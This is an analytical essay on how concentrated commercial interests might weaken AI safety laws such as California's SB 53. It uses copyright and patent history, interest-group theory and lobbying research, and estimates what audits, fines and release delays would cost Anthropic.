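# How commercial stakes in AI may shape future safety law: evidence from copyright and patent history

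## Safety duties, intellectual property and interest groups

AI safety laws place duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws aimed at catastrophic accidents and misuse. Each law contains several safety provisions, which are single duties or powers such as a reporting deadline or an outside audit. Lawmakers can keep, trim or drop each provision separately. Only a handful of companies train such models, and a blocked release or a large damages award could cost one of them a lot of money. If a safety law could cost a few companies billions, which of its provisions would survive?

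AI safety law is too new for its own history to show how commercial stakes may shape it. Copyright and patent law have much longer histories, in which companies with large stakes have repeatedly helped write the rules that govern them.

### The provisions of an AI safety law

Eight kinds of provision recur. Several of the examples come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53.

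- Published safety plans: a developer writes down how it will find and limit severe risks, and publishes the document. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish such a plan, follow it and review it at least once a year.
- Incident reporting: a developer tells an authority when something has gone seriously wrong. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
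- Whistleblower protection: an employee can report a danger without losing the job over it. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who assess or manage safety risks and who report a specific and substantial danger to the public.
- Independent audits: an outsider checks the developer's work. Illinois requires leading developers to submit to a yearly third-party audit of whether they keep to their own safety plans, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.
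- Power to block or correct a release: a regulator can keep a model off the market or order changes to it. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a provision of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Liability: whoever causes harm pays for it. A new EU directive, in the European Parliament's summary, lets people claim compensation for damage from defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.
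- Penalties: the state fines a company that breaks the rules. Illinois set a ceiling of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).
- Size thresholds: a law covers only companies or models above a certain size. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and saves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

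The last two items determine how much force the items above them have, though they look like technicalities. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a company becomes a large developer. A legislator could change what the law does by altering one number, without changing any of the duties in the text.

Here, an amendment "weakens" a provision if it limits whom the provision covers, what it requires, when it applies or how officials enforce it, whether or not the change is wise. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's drafters cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was before the legislature, and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from the ban on misleading claims. Both changes weakened the bill, but the second arguably improved it, because an honest mistake about a poorly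 understood risk is not a deception.

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026. All nine call for a published safety plan, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 included a duty to be able to shut a model down, which the newer state bills leave out. Lawmakers have added and removed audit duties between drafts. CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This pattern fits equally well with companies pushing out whatever would cost them most and with lawmakers dropping ideas that nobody yet knew how to carry out. A few years of bills are not enough evidence to distinguish these explanations.

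### Copyright and patents

Copyright gives the author of a book, song, film or computer program the exclusive right to copy, adapt and sell it, in the United States usually for the author's life plus 70 years. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, generally for 20 years from the application, in return for publishing how it works. Companies often own both kinds of rights. The usual justification, according to the Mercatus Center, is that imitators would otherwise take the profits and creators would lose their reason to create. But exclusive rights also keep people from using what already exists. Posner (2005), a judge and a leading figure in the economic study of law, describes a tension between incentives and access. Longer or broader rights benefit owners, while others face higher prices or forgo uses.

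This makes the history of intellectual property useful evidence. The history is well documented and goes back at least to 1790, when the first federal copyright statute was passed. *Digital Copyright* (Litman, 2006), for example, traces how American copyright statutes came out of bargaining among the affected industries. The history also includes repeated conflicts between a few firms, each with a lot to gain, and a very large number of readers, listeners, patients and small competitors.

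The writers who draw political lessons from this record are seldom neutral. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, published its summary to promote a study by the economists Alex Tabarrok and Eli Dourado, who think American policy has produced results worse than the problem it set out to solve. Dourado also wrote the lead essay for an issue of Cato Unbound (2014), a libertarian online journal, arguing that patent holders are a concentrated interest whose lobbying outmatches the public's. The journal's editors cautioned that some of what patent holders want may be legitimate, and the same caution applies to AI companies. They added that the main harm of a bad patent policy is innovation that never happens, which almost nobody can notice. Safety law has a similar difficulty, because nobody can point to the accident that an audit prevented.

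### Concentrated and diffuse interests

A concentrated interest is a small group whose members each have a large stake in a law, while a diffuse interest is a large group whose members each have a small or uncertain stake. In an invented example, a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and spare 300 million people an expected loss of $10 each. The rule would cost $1 billion in total and be worth $3 billion, so the public should want it. But any one of the companies would save money by spending $50 million to defeat the rule, while very few people would spend an evening defending it to save $10.

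It also would not help much if people cared slightly more. Everyone would enjoy the safer world whether or not they had paid for the campaign, so each person does best by leaving the work to others. The five companies face this collective action problem too, but they can contact one another directly, and each would notice if another failed to pay its share.

The economist Mancur Olson made this argument famous. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, draws the practical lesson that the strength of the organised groups on each side is a better guide to a political outcome than opinion polls. Politicians want votes, and voters who have not heard of an issue, or whose votes will not depend on it, give them no reason to act.

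The future victims of AI accidents are an extreme case of a diffuse interest. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter by the political scientist Charles Cameron, uses the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms from AI are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. These features are also a further obstacle to organising, because they make it hard for the people harmed to find one another or to know whom to blame.

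None of this amounts to regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes a rule or a regulator to serve the industry at the public's expense. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for capture. The outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence must have caused it. A bad law is therefore not capture if companies had no hand in it, and neither is a good amendment that a company drafted. Companies also know things about their models that officials need to learn, so shutting them out would leave officials less informed.

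Capture can also produce either too much regulation or too little. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms welcome heavy rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. When Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, most worried instead about rules too weak to matter or no rules at all. Most also did not think American AI policy was captured, though the interviews took place before any of the state laws passed. The first condition is hard to apply. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews said regulation should prevent harm, but across all the interviews they named 14 different goals, some of which conflict, so it is much easier to show that a company got its way than to show capture.

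### Wilson's four types of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that capture explained much. His 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation* collected studies of nine regulatory programmes. According to *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), Wilson compared a single theory of regulatory politics to a single theory of disease in that book. He proposed asking whether a policy's costs fall on a few people or many, and whether its benefits go to a few or many. The answers give four types of politics. The examples below draw on Cameron's chapter and on a teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

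| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: telecommunications law, where rival companies fight over the same markets | Entrepreneurial politics: closing a tax loophole |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: opening a tax loophole for one industry | Majoritarian politics: raising welfare payments |

The loophole appears in both cells because closing it reverses who gains and who loses. An industry seeking a tax break lobbies hard, and the taxpayers who make up the difference rarely notice. When somebody tries to close the loophole, the industry resists and the taxpayers still rarely notice, so the attempt needs a political entrepreneur, meaning a legislator, campaigner or journalist willing to organise on behalf of taxpayers who will not do it themselves.

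Extending copyright terms is an example of client politics, since a few owners gain and many users each pay a little. AI safety law seems to be the reverse, with costs falling on a few developers and benefits spread across the public. In both cases a concentrated interest faces a diffuse public, but copyright owners needed a legislature to pass something, while AI companies often need only to stop or trim a bill. Blocking is easier because a bill must pass every committee and both chambers, then avoid a governor's veto. In this respect, the copyright record may understate how well a concentrated interest can do.

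Some would class AI safety law as interest-group politics rather than put it in the entrepreneurial cell, partly because its supporters are organised. On that view, a safety bill is a contest between two lobbies. According to the California State Assembly, three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and labour organisations, AI safety groups and the developer Anthropic backed it. The R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of AI regulation, says a diverse ecosystem of safety advocates stokes public fears to advance its policies.

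Others would dispute who bears the burden. If safety rules delay useful medicines or tools, the harm spreads to everyone who would have used them, and the politics looks more majoritarian. If the rules instead burden small rivals more than large developers, an established company could be the client. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, and a licence can protect both the public and the company that holds it.

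The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, raises a more basic objection, which is that often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. With AI, experts disagree on how probable the severe risks are, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), so they must also disagree on how much anyone gains from preventing them. Cameron abandons Wilson's two questions for a related reason. He argues that politics determines who bears the cost of a policy, and he sorts policies by whether each side is organised. SB 53 supports his argument. Legislators chose a $500 million revenue threshold that keeps the heaviest duties on a few rich companies, and a lower one would have spread the cost and created more opponents.

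The entrepreneurial cell is still the best starting point for classifying most safety duties. Advocacy groups can speak for future victims, but those victims cannot fund the groups, vote as a bloc or punish a politician who fails them. Some individual provisions may belong in other cells. An audit requirement creates paid work for auditing firms, which then have a concentrated interest in keeping it. The balance may also shift over time. Callander describes a race in which officials try to learn what rules AI needs before the industry grows strong enough to refuse them.

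### Forecasting from past cases

Past cases can support a forecast if they reveal a mechanism that recurs. If a few companies with a shared stake repeatedly narrowed technical provisions while the public paid little attention, and did so across decades and industries, then finding the same conditions around an AI bill is a reason to expect similar narrowing. The cases don't provide a numerical probability, however. Eight lobbying victories in ten famous cases would not imply an 80 percent chance of another, because famous cases are not a random sample.

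Wilson's book has this weakness. He acknowledged that its agencies were "selected by no particular plan", and DeLong found the chapters too unsystematic to convince readers not already inclined to agree. The problem is worse when writers choose cases because the outcome was striking. Histories of copyright concentrate on the laws that industries won and give little space to amendments that failed in committee. Cases that the public side won are the best check on this, especially where the companies had just as much at stake.

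Hindsight also distorts the record by making a result look like a plan. When Congress created the Federal Circuit, a specialised court, in 1982, its stated aim was to make patent rulings uniform, and many people supported the court for that reason. The essay in Cato Unbound describes how the court has made American patent law more severe over three decades. A reader who knows that outcome will easily see the court's creation as a victory for patent holders. What participants said and expected at the time is better evidence of cause than what happened afterwards.

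Legislators and companies may also know this history and act on it. DeLong observed that once capture theory became popular, it changed the regulatory politics of the 1960s and 1970s it was meant to describe. A legislator who expects companies to get an audit requirement removed might include one to trade it away for something else. Its removal would then look like a defeat, even though it was part of the bargain.

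## Why a few companies can outweigh a large public

### Olson's argument in numbers

Suppose a safety duty costs five companies $100 million a year each and is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million households. In total, the households gain $1 billion a year and the companies lose $500 million. The companies may still defeat the duty, as Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), because each of them has far more reason than any household to pay for a campaign.

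Suppose also that the first $1 million of campaigning, by either side, moves the odds by 2 percentage points. A company that spends $1 million to defeat the duty can expect to save $2 million in the first year (2 percent of $100 million), so it comes out ahead even if the other four pay nothing. A household that gives $10 to defend the duty moves the odds by 0.00002 points, which is worth about $200 to all the households together but only 0.0002 cents to itself. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay for the shared benefit alone, and "latent" if no member does.

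The companies have a milder version of the same problem. Each keeps only a fifth of the savings, so it would stop spending once another $1 million moved the odds by less than 1 point. If the five acted as one company, they would keep spending until another $1 million moved the odds by less than 0.2 points.

Lobbying data roughly fit this picture. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a review of the economic research by Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), reports that only 766 of 7,646 American public companies lobbied the federal government in 2017, and that their sales were almost four times those of the rest. Business associations account for less than a quarter of lobbying spending, so most companies that lobby pay for it themselves. Size alone could explain some of this, because a small company cannot afford a Washington office. More direct evidence comes from a climate bill that Congress considered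 in 2009 and 2010. The economist Ashwin Rode estimated how much the bill would change each company's value and found that companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying over it.

Olson's argument explains less well who gives to public causes. If one household in 10,000 cared enough to give $100, the defenders would have $1 million too. A foundation can fund a whole organisation without expecting any return. Olson thought large membership groups survive by selling their members something else, such as insurance or a journal, and using the proceeds to pay for lobbying. That fits professional associations better than environmental or AI safety groups, which offer supporters little besides the cause. Households also vote, and a politician who expects them to notice a decision has a reason to defend the duty even without a campaign.

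### What it would cost to remove a duty

Having money to spend does not help a company if the government puts a high price on what it wants. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, built a model of that price. They had tariffs in mind, but the model works for any provision that matters a great deal to a few organised companies. The government chooses the policy with the highest value of

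G = ΣCᵢ + aW

- G is the total that the government tries to maximise.
- ΣCᵢ is the sum of political contributions, where Cᵢ is the amount from lobby i.
- W is the welfare of the whole population in dollars, including the companies' profits.
- a is the weight on welfare. If a is 3, the government would give up $3 of contributions to make the population $1 better off.

Each lobby first offers a schedule of payments that depends on the policy chosen. The government then picks a policy and collects.

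To see when a safety duty survives, let B be its benefit to households and L its cost to the companies, and assume that only the companies have a lobby. Dropping the duty lowers welfare by B − L, which the government counts as a loss of a(B − L). The companies must pay at least that much to change its mind, and they will not pay more than L, the amount they would save. The duty therefore survives if a(B − L) is greater than L, which rearranges to

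B/L > 1 + 1/a

In the example above, B is $1 billion and L is $500 million, so the duty stays in place if a is greater than 1. If a is 0.5, the companies can have the duty removed for $250 million and save $500 million. If a is 2, removal would cost them $1 billion, and they would do better to comply.

The result changes if the households can make offers too. If everyone belonged to some lobby, the government would choose whatever was best in total. *Protection for Sale* (Goldberg and Maggi, 1999) makes this point about tariffs. With *a* at 0.5, even a group bidding on behalf of just over a quarter of the households would save the duty.

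Economists have estimated *a* from the pattern of trade barriers. *Is Protection Really for Sale?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2008) collects results from four studies, by Goldberg and Maggi, Gawande and Bandyopadhyay, Mitra and colleagues, and McCalman, and discusses a fifth, by Kee and colleagues, that used a different method. The last column below applies the formula to each estimate, but only as an illustration, since nobody has estimated *a* for AI law.

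| Study | Estimate of a | Benefit a duty needs per $1 of cost in order to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Kee and colleagues | 0.2 | $6.00 |
| McCalman | 40.88 | $1.024 |
| Goldberg and Maggi | 70.43 | $1.014 |
| Mitra and colleagues | 85.11 | $1.012 |
| Gawande and Bandyopadhyay | 3,175 | $1.0003 |

Taken literally, the four high estimates mean that companies can hardly ever buy a harmful policy. By Goldberg and Maggi's estimate, companies would have to spend about $35 billion to remove the duty in the example.

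Imai and colleagues give good reasons not to take the estimates of *a* literally. The studies inferred *a* from which industries had trade barriers, without using the size of contributions. Kee and colleagues did use contributions when they studied foreign lobbying for access to the American market, and found that the government valued a dollar of contributions five times as much as a dollar of welfare. Another study found that the model also fits EU tariffs, although EU rules prohibit contributions to the officials concerned.

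Imai and colleagues also describe a simulation in which the government takes no contributions. The government restricts imports once they pass a set level, but only for organised industries, because only they ask for protection. The standard statistical test gave results close to the published ones when run on the simulated data. The trade evidence therefore supports the claim that organised industries get different treatment, but does little to show whether they pay for it. An AI company with a good legal team might likewise get an exemption because it was the only company to request one.

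The model also assumes that the government knows W. With AI safety, officials have to guess at the benefit. If they came to believe the duty was worth $4 a household instead of $10, its apparent benefit would be $400 million, less than its cost, and even a government that cared only about welfare would drop it. Changing the estimate could be much cheaper for the companies than paying the price.

### Why political donations are so small

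Companies give surprisingly little to politicians. American agriculture received $22 billion in subsidies in 2000, while its political action committees, which collect money for candidates, gave less than $3.7 million in that election cycle. Bombardini and Trebbi calculate that this is about $6,000 of subsidy for each dollar given. Economists call this gap Tullock's puzzle, after Gordon Tullock. If donations bought policy at such a low price, other groups would bid for the same favours until the return fell.

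Donations may buy very little. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, found that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. After accounting for differences among legislators and their constituents, they found little connection between money and votes.

An industry can offer politicians votes as well as donations. About 4 million voters were connected to agriculture, and Bombardini and Trebbi estimate that winning a vote through campaign spending costs $200 to $400. Counting those votes as contributions worth $400 each lowers the return from $6,000 to about $14 per dollar. Frontier developers have few employees for their revenue, so they probably have less influence through votes than farmers do. They can, however, threaten to spend, and such a threat can affect a bill before any candidate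 receives money. When the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI, according to an expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues.

Companies also spend far more on lobbying than on donations. Bombardini and Trebbi put federal lobbying at $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year, compared with $200 million to $250 million in committee donations to candidates. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists give selected legislators policy information, political intelligence and labour. They mostly help legislators who already agree with them, which would make no sense if the aim were to buy or change votes.

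To see how the subsidy works, suppose a legislator wants both stronger audits and lighter rules for small developers, and has 100 hours of staff time. Drafting an amendment on either subject takes 50 hours, so she can propose one of each. A company's lawyers then offer to do most of the work on the small-developer amendments, so each takes only 10 hours of her staff's time. She can now propose five of those in the time one took before, though she could also spend the saved hours on audits. The company has not changed her opinions, but she will probably do more of what it wants. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias as saying that legislators end up spending more of their time on the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests also support.

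This kind of help probably matters most for technical provisions, where drafting is hard and few legislators have their own experts. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, argue that lobbyists also subsidise individual legislators who challenge government agencies' decisions, which otherwise takes much effort for little reward. But advocacy groups can provide the same service. A group with three good lawyers might well draft a better bill than a frontier developer, even though it could never outbid the developer in Grossman and Helpman's auction.

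The effect of this lobbying is hard to measure. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a study by Karam Kang of 538 energy policies that one Congress considered, of which only 8 percent became law. Policies with no lobbying passed 1 percent of the time, while those on which two or more industry groups lobbied passed 24 percent of the time. Kang estimated that lobbying itself changed a policy's chances by only 0.02 to 0.42 percentage points, so the gap mostly reflects which proposals attracted lobbyists. She still estimated returns of 137 to 152 percent on lobbying, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million. Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that the model is wrong somewhere. Even so, changing the odds on a $500 million provision by 0.2 percentage points is worth $1 million on average, which can justify substantial spending on lobbying.

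### Callander's race

In the race that Callander describes, officials usually cannot write the right rules before the companies grow powerful, though doing so would avoid much of this trouble. Laboratory tests show only some of what a new technology does, and most harms become visible only when people use it widely. That wide use also makes the industry bigger, which gives it more political power.

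Callander lists four sources of an industry's political power: the number of voters in the industry and its supply chain, how sympathetic the public is to its message, its money, and whether its supporters live where elections are close. Market success does not increase all four equally, but it can bring political power quickly. He notes that the cryptocurrency industry used the wealth of its largest companies to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Early leaders can also use their power against newcomers by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own products, and they could use a safety standard in this way.

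Growth need not favour the companies. In the notation above, it raises L, the cost of a duty to the industry, but a more widely used technology can also do more damage, which raises B. The companies gain the advantage only if their power grows faster than the harm and officials' knowledge of it. Officials and voters could also learn a great deal within a week of a bad accident.

Callander's first remedy is to keep market power out of politics by giving an independent agency authority over AI early on. He would prefer a new agency, but thinks clearly assigning the job to an existing one would at least stop companies from seeking out whichever agency suits them best. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the US Senate, so companies would struggle to overturn the agency's powers by statute, but the same rule makes the agency hard to create. Hall and Miler's work also suggests companies can pressure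 an agency through individual legislators without changing any statute. Callander illustrates the remedy with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and asks how finance would look if Congress had created it before the malpractice of the 2000s instead of after. But the example counts against a strict version of his theory, because Congress created the bureau when finance was already one of the country's most powerful industries.

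His second remedy is for regulators to separate the companies with the most money from those with the most jobs and the most popular products, so that no company has all of these political strengths. Rival companies would then lobby against one another, and officials would learn from their arguments. This seems harder to achieve than the safety duties it is meant to protect, since breaking up companies threatens them more than an audit does. Separate companies can also lobby together through trade associations, which generally oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI, according to one expert in Wei and colleagues' study. Callander also cites his own work with Hongyi Li showing that officials find it harder to get companies to reveal what they know about harms when the market is more competitive, so splitting up the industry might make it more secretive while weakening its lobbying.

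### How often business gets its way

The arguments so far explain why companies could win. Three large bodies of research in political science ask how often they do.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) avoided the bias of studying only famous cases by asking a random sample of registered lobbyists in Washington which issue each had worked on most recently. It followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years. In about six in ten cases, policy did not change. The side with more money won only slightly more often than chance. One reason is that both sides were usually coalitions of rich and poor groups. Another is that existing policy already reflected earlier victories, so the richer side often didn't need to win anything new.

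For AI safety, the law's resistance to change matters more than the weak effect of money. This resistance helps companies while a duty is only proposed, and helps the public once the duty is law. It also makes companies' influence easy to miss because, as Bombardini and Trebbi note, they often lobby to keep things as they are, and when they succeed, the statutes don't change.

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about a proposed policy change, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They then compared the influence of middle-income people, affluent people (those near the top tenth of incomes) and major interest groups. Going from the least to the most support among affluent people raised the predicted chance of adoption by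 76 percentage points. The same shift raised it by 56 points for interest groups and by 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, for middle-income people.

Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to separate their influence with a statistical model. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that middle-income and affluent majorities disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle on 47 percent. Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that the method can badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people, and noted that the model accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. These replies weaken the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence. They weaken the result for interest groups less. That result is the one relevant to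 AI companies, but it also comes from a model that leaves most of the variation unexplained.

An average over 1,779 questions can also hide large differences between them. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) argues that business influence depends on salience, or how much attention voters give an issue. He studied corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and measured salience by newspaper coverage. When few voters were watching, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians deferred to their expertise and had nothing to gain by opposing them. Executive pay angered the public far more, which gave politicians a reason to defy business.

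Culpepper studied only a few cases, and public attention often follows a scandal that would have hurt business anyway. But his argument helps reconcile the other two studies, since lobbying money may have more influence on the many questions that voters ignore. The argument also applies within a single bill. Voters may hear that a legislature is considering an AI safety law, but few will follow a dispute over the definition of a large developer or the maximum fine. A well-publicized bill can therefore pass with its least noticed provisions rewritten.

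### Evidence from AI policy

Researchers have not yet measured how lobbying affects AI safety law, but they have begun to catalogue the methods. Wei and colleagues also asked in their 17 interviews which channels AI companies used to influence American policy. In 15 interviews, interviewees named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information, such as withholding details about models, in 9. They named donations and gifts as important in only 4.

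Several answers closely match Hall and Deardorff's account. One expert said that some government posts exist only because outsiders pay for them, and that companies can supply what the government does not fund. A former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be capture, or it may reflect a better understanding of the subject. The staffer also said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where officials cannot match them.

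These counts show which channels experts noticed but don't measure whether those channels worked. The interviewers showed each expert a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random and excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, including lobbying, private meetings, revolving-door jobs and exaggerated claims about products. They looked for these in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. The most common justification for industry positions, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

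The method has serious limits. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. At first they identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and agreed on none in 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. The choice of articles affected the results even more. Lobbying came up in 40 percent of the 25 articles the researchers had collected themselves, but in only 3 percent of the 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage.

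Birhane and colleagues also count some things as capture that Wei and colleagues would not, such as breaking an existing privacy or copyright law, whether or not the breach affected any new rule. They don't claim that the mechanisms caused particular outcomes. News agencies report summits and lawsuits more readily than a lawyer's suggested wording for a definition, so the low figure for Reuters doesn't show that lobbying is rare. Comparing successive drafts of a bill with what companies asked for is a better way to find that kind of influence.

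## What each safety duty would cost AI companies

Companies have the most reason to fight the provisions that would cost them the most, so comparing drafts of a bill is more informative if we know roughly how much each change was worth to them. A safety duty can take up a frontier developer's staff time, expose its trade secrets, make it liable for damages, or reduce its sales by delaying the release of a new model.

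### Plans, reports, audits and liability

Safety plans are cheap to write, since leading developers already publish them. The cost comes from having to follow them. Anthropic's plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets extra safety rules for when AI dramatically speeds up the company's own progress. Anthropic told investors on 2 November 2026 that it might soon reach that point (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and on 10 November it said it had. Skipping a promised precaution could now lead to a fine under SB 53, and anyone suing the company could quote the plan in court, so a developer can reduce this cost by promising less.

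Incident reporting takes a small team that can meet a 24-hour deadline. Companies worry more that a report may reveal a weakness to attackers or give evidence to someone they have harmed. Whistleblower protection costs almost nothing until there is a dispute. The company then loses control over what officials learn and may have to defend against a retaliation claim.

A company pays a fee for an outside audit and spends a good deal of staff time on it. It may also have to show outsiders its unreleased models and training methods, and a leak to a rival could hurt it far more than the fee. Companies may therefore care more about what an auditor can see, and who else reads the results, than about whether the law requires an audit.

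Liability is harder to price because the cost depends on a rare event. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer's lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). If a developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage (an invented figure), its expected liability would be $100 million a year. But Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the bill partly restated existing duties. Ordinary negligence law might already make the developer pay some of that amount, and the bill would have added only the rest.

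Size thresholds determine which companies bear these costs. Anthropic's annualized revenue is more than 130 times SB 53's $500 million threshold, so a modest increase in the threshold would not exempt it. A threshold based on computing power is easier to stay under. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell outside SB 1047. They would prefer a threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research or computing. Measuring the computing used for each model also costs money. Developers would need to know, for example, whether failed training runs count, and two states might set different rules.

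### A fine, an audit and a 90-day delay

Anthropic's stock market filings make it possible to compare three of these costs. Its revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.956 billion, Rijo reports. The comparison rests on four assumptions:

- Annual revenue is four times that quarter's, or $67.8 billion.
- The company pays California's maximum fine of $1 million once.
- A yearly audit costs $10 million, including staff time. This is a guess, and a thorough audit could cost several times as much.
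- A major release slips by 90 days, during which the company would normally take in $16.7 billion. It loses a fraction *f* of that revenue, never recovers it and saves no costs.

The delay then costs 90/365 × *f* of annual revenue.

| | Cost | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine, once | $1 million | 0.0015% |
| Yearly outside audit | $10 million | 0.015% |
| 90-day delay, *f* = 1% | $167 million | 0.25% |
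| 90-day delay, *f* = 10% | $1.67 billion | 2.5% |
| 90-day delay, *f* = 80% | $13.4 billion | 20% |

The result depends heavily on *f*. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) gives the highest value, reporting that models no more than six months old bring in over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Losing all of that revenue is implausible, because most customers would keep paying for the older model.

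Revenue growth gives a better upper estimate. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a new model caused the whole rise, and a delay would have prevented it, *f* would be about 32 percent and the delay would cost 8 percent of annual revenue. Even this may be too high, because revenue grew by 47 percent in a quarter that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) describes as a weak period for Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'.

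The ranking is much less sensitive to *f*. A delay costs more than the audit once *f* passes 0.06 percent, and even if the audit cost $100 million, that threshold would be only 0.6 percent. Profit would also fall by a larger percentage than revenue, because most of the company's costs would continue. A loss of $1.67 billion would have turned Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss.

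The fine is small enough to weaken the duties it enforces, because a company that cared only about money would rather pay $1 million than commission a $10 million audit, let alone wait 90 days. Court orders, bad publicity and fines for repeated violations could change that, so how a law counts violations may matter as much as the maximum fine for each one.

The calculation covers only sales. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to help build better AI. He says the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. A rule that also kept staff from using a new model could therefore cost much more than the table's figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has nevertheless proposed an industry-wide waiting period for that use.

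### What raises the stakes in late 2026

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The previous record was the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic's opening share price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). A 1 percent fall from $2 trillion would cost shareholders $20 billion, which is 20,000 times California's maximum fine.

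A listing also lets investors compare a company with its rivals every quarter. If OpenAI released a more powerful model first, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. The pressure would come through the share price, which affects what employees' shares are worth and how cheaply the company can raise money. Shareholders could not simply vote for faster releases, because under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters and an independent trust can choose most of the board.

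Going public makes some safety duties cheaper, because securities law already requires public companies to describe their risks. Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages on risk, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

The race to secure data centres makes delay more expensive. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Like debt payments, these payments are due whether or not a new model is on sale. Companies that borrow to build their own data centres also owe interest during a delay. Anthropic could survive one delay,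 as Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion even before the listing. Repeated delays would be more dangerous because the company has planned its spending around rapid growth.

Frequent model releases add to the problem. If a model earns most of its revenue in about its first six months, a 90-day wait could use up half that time. The same wait would matter much less for a product that sold well for ten years.

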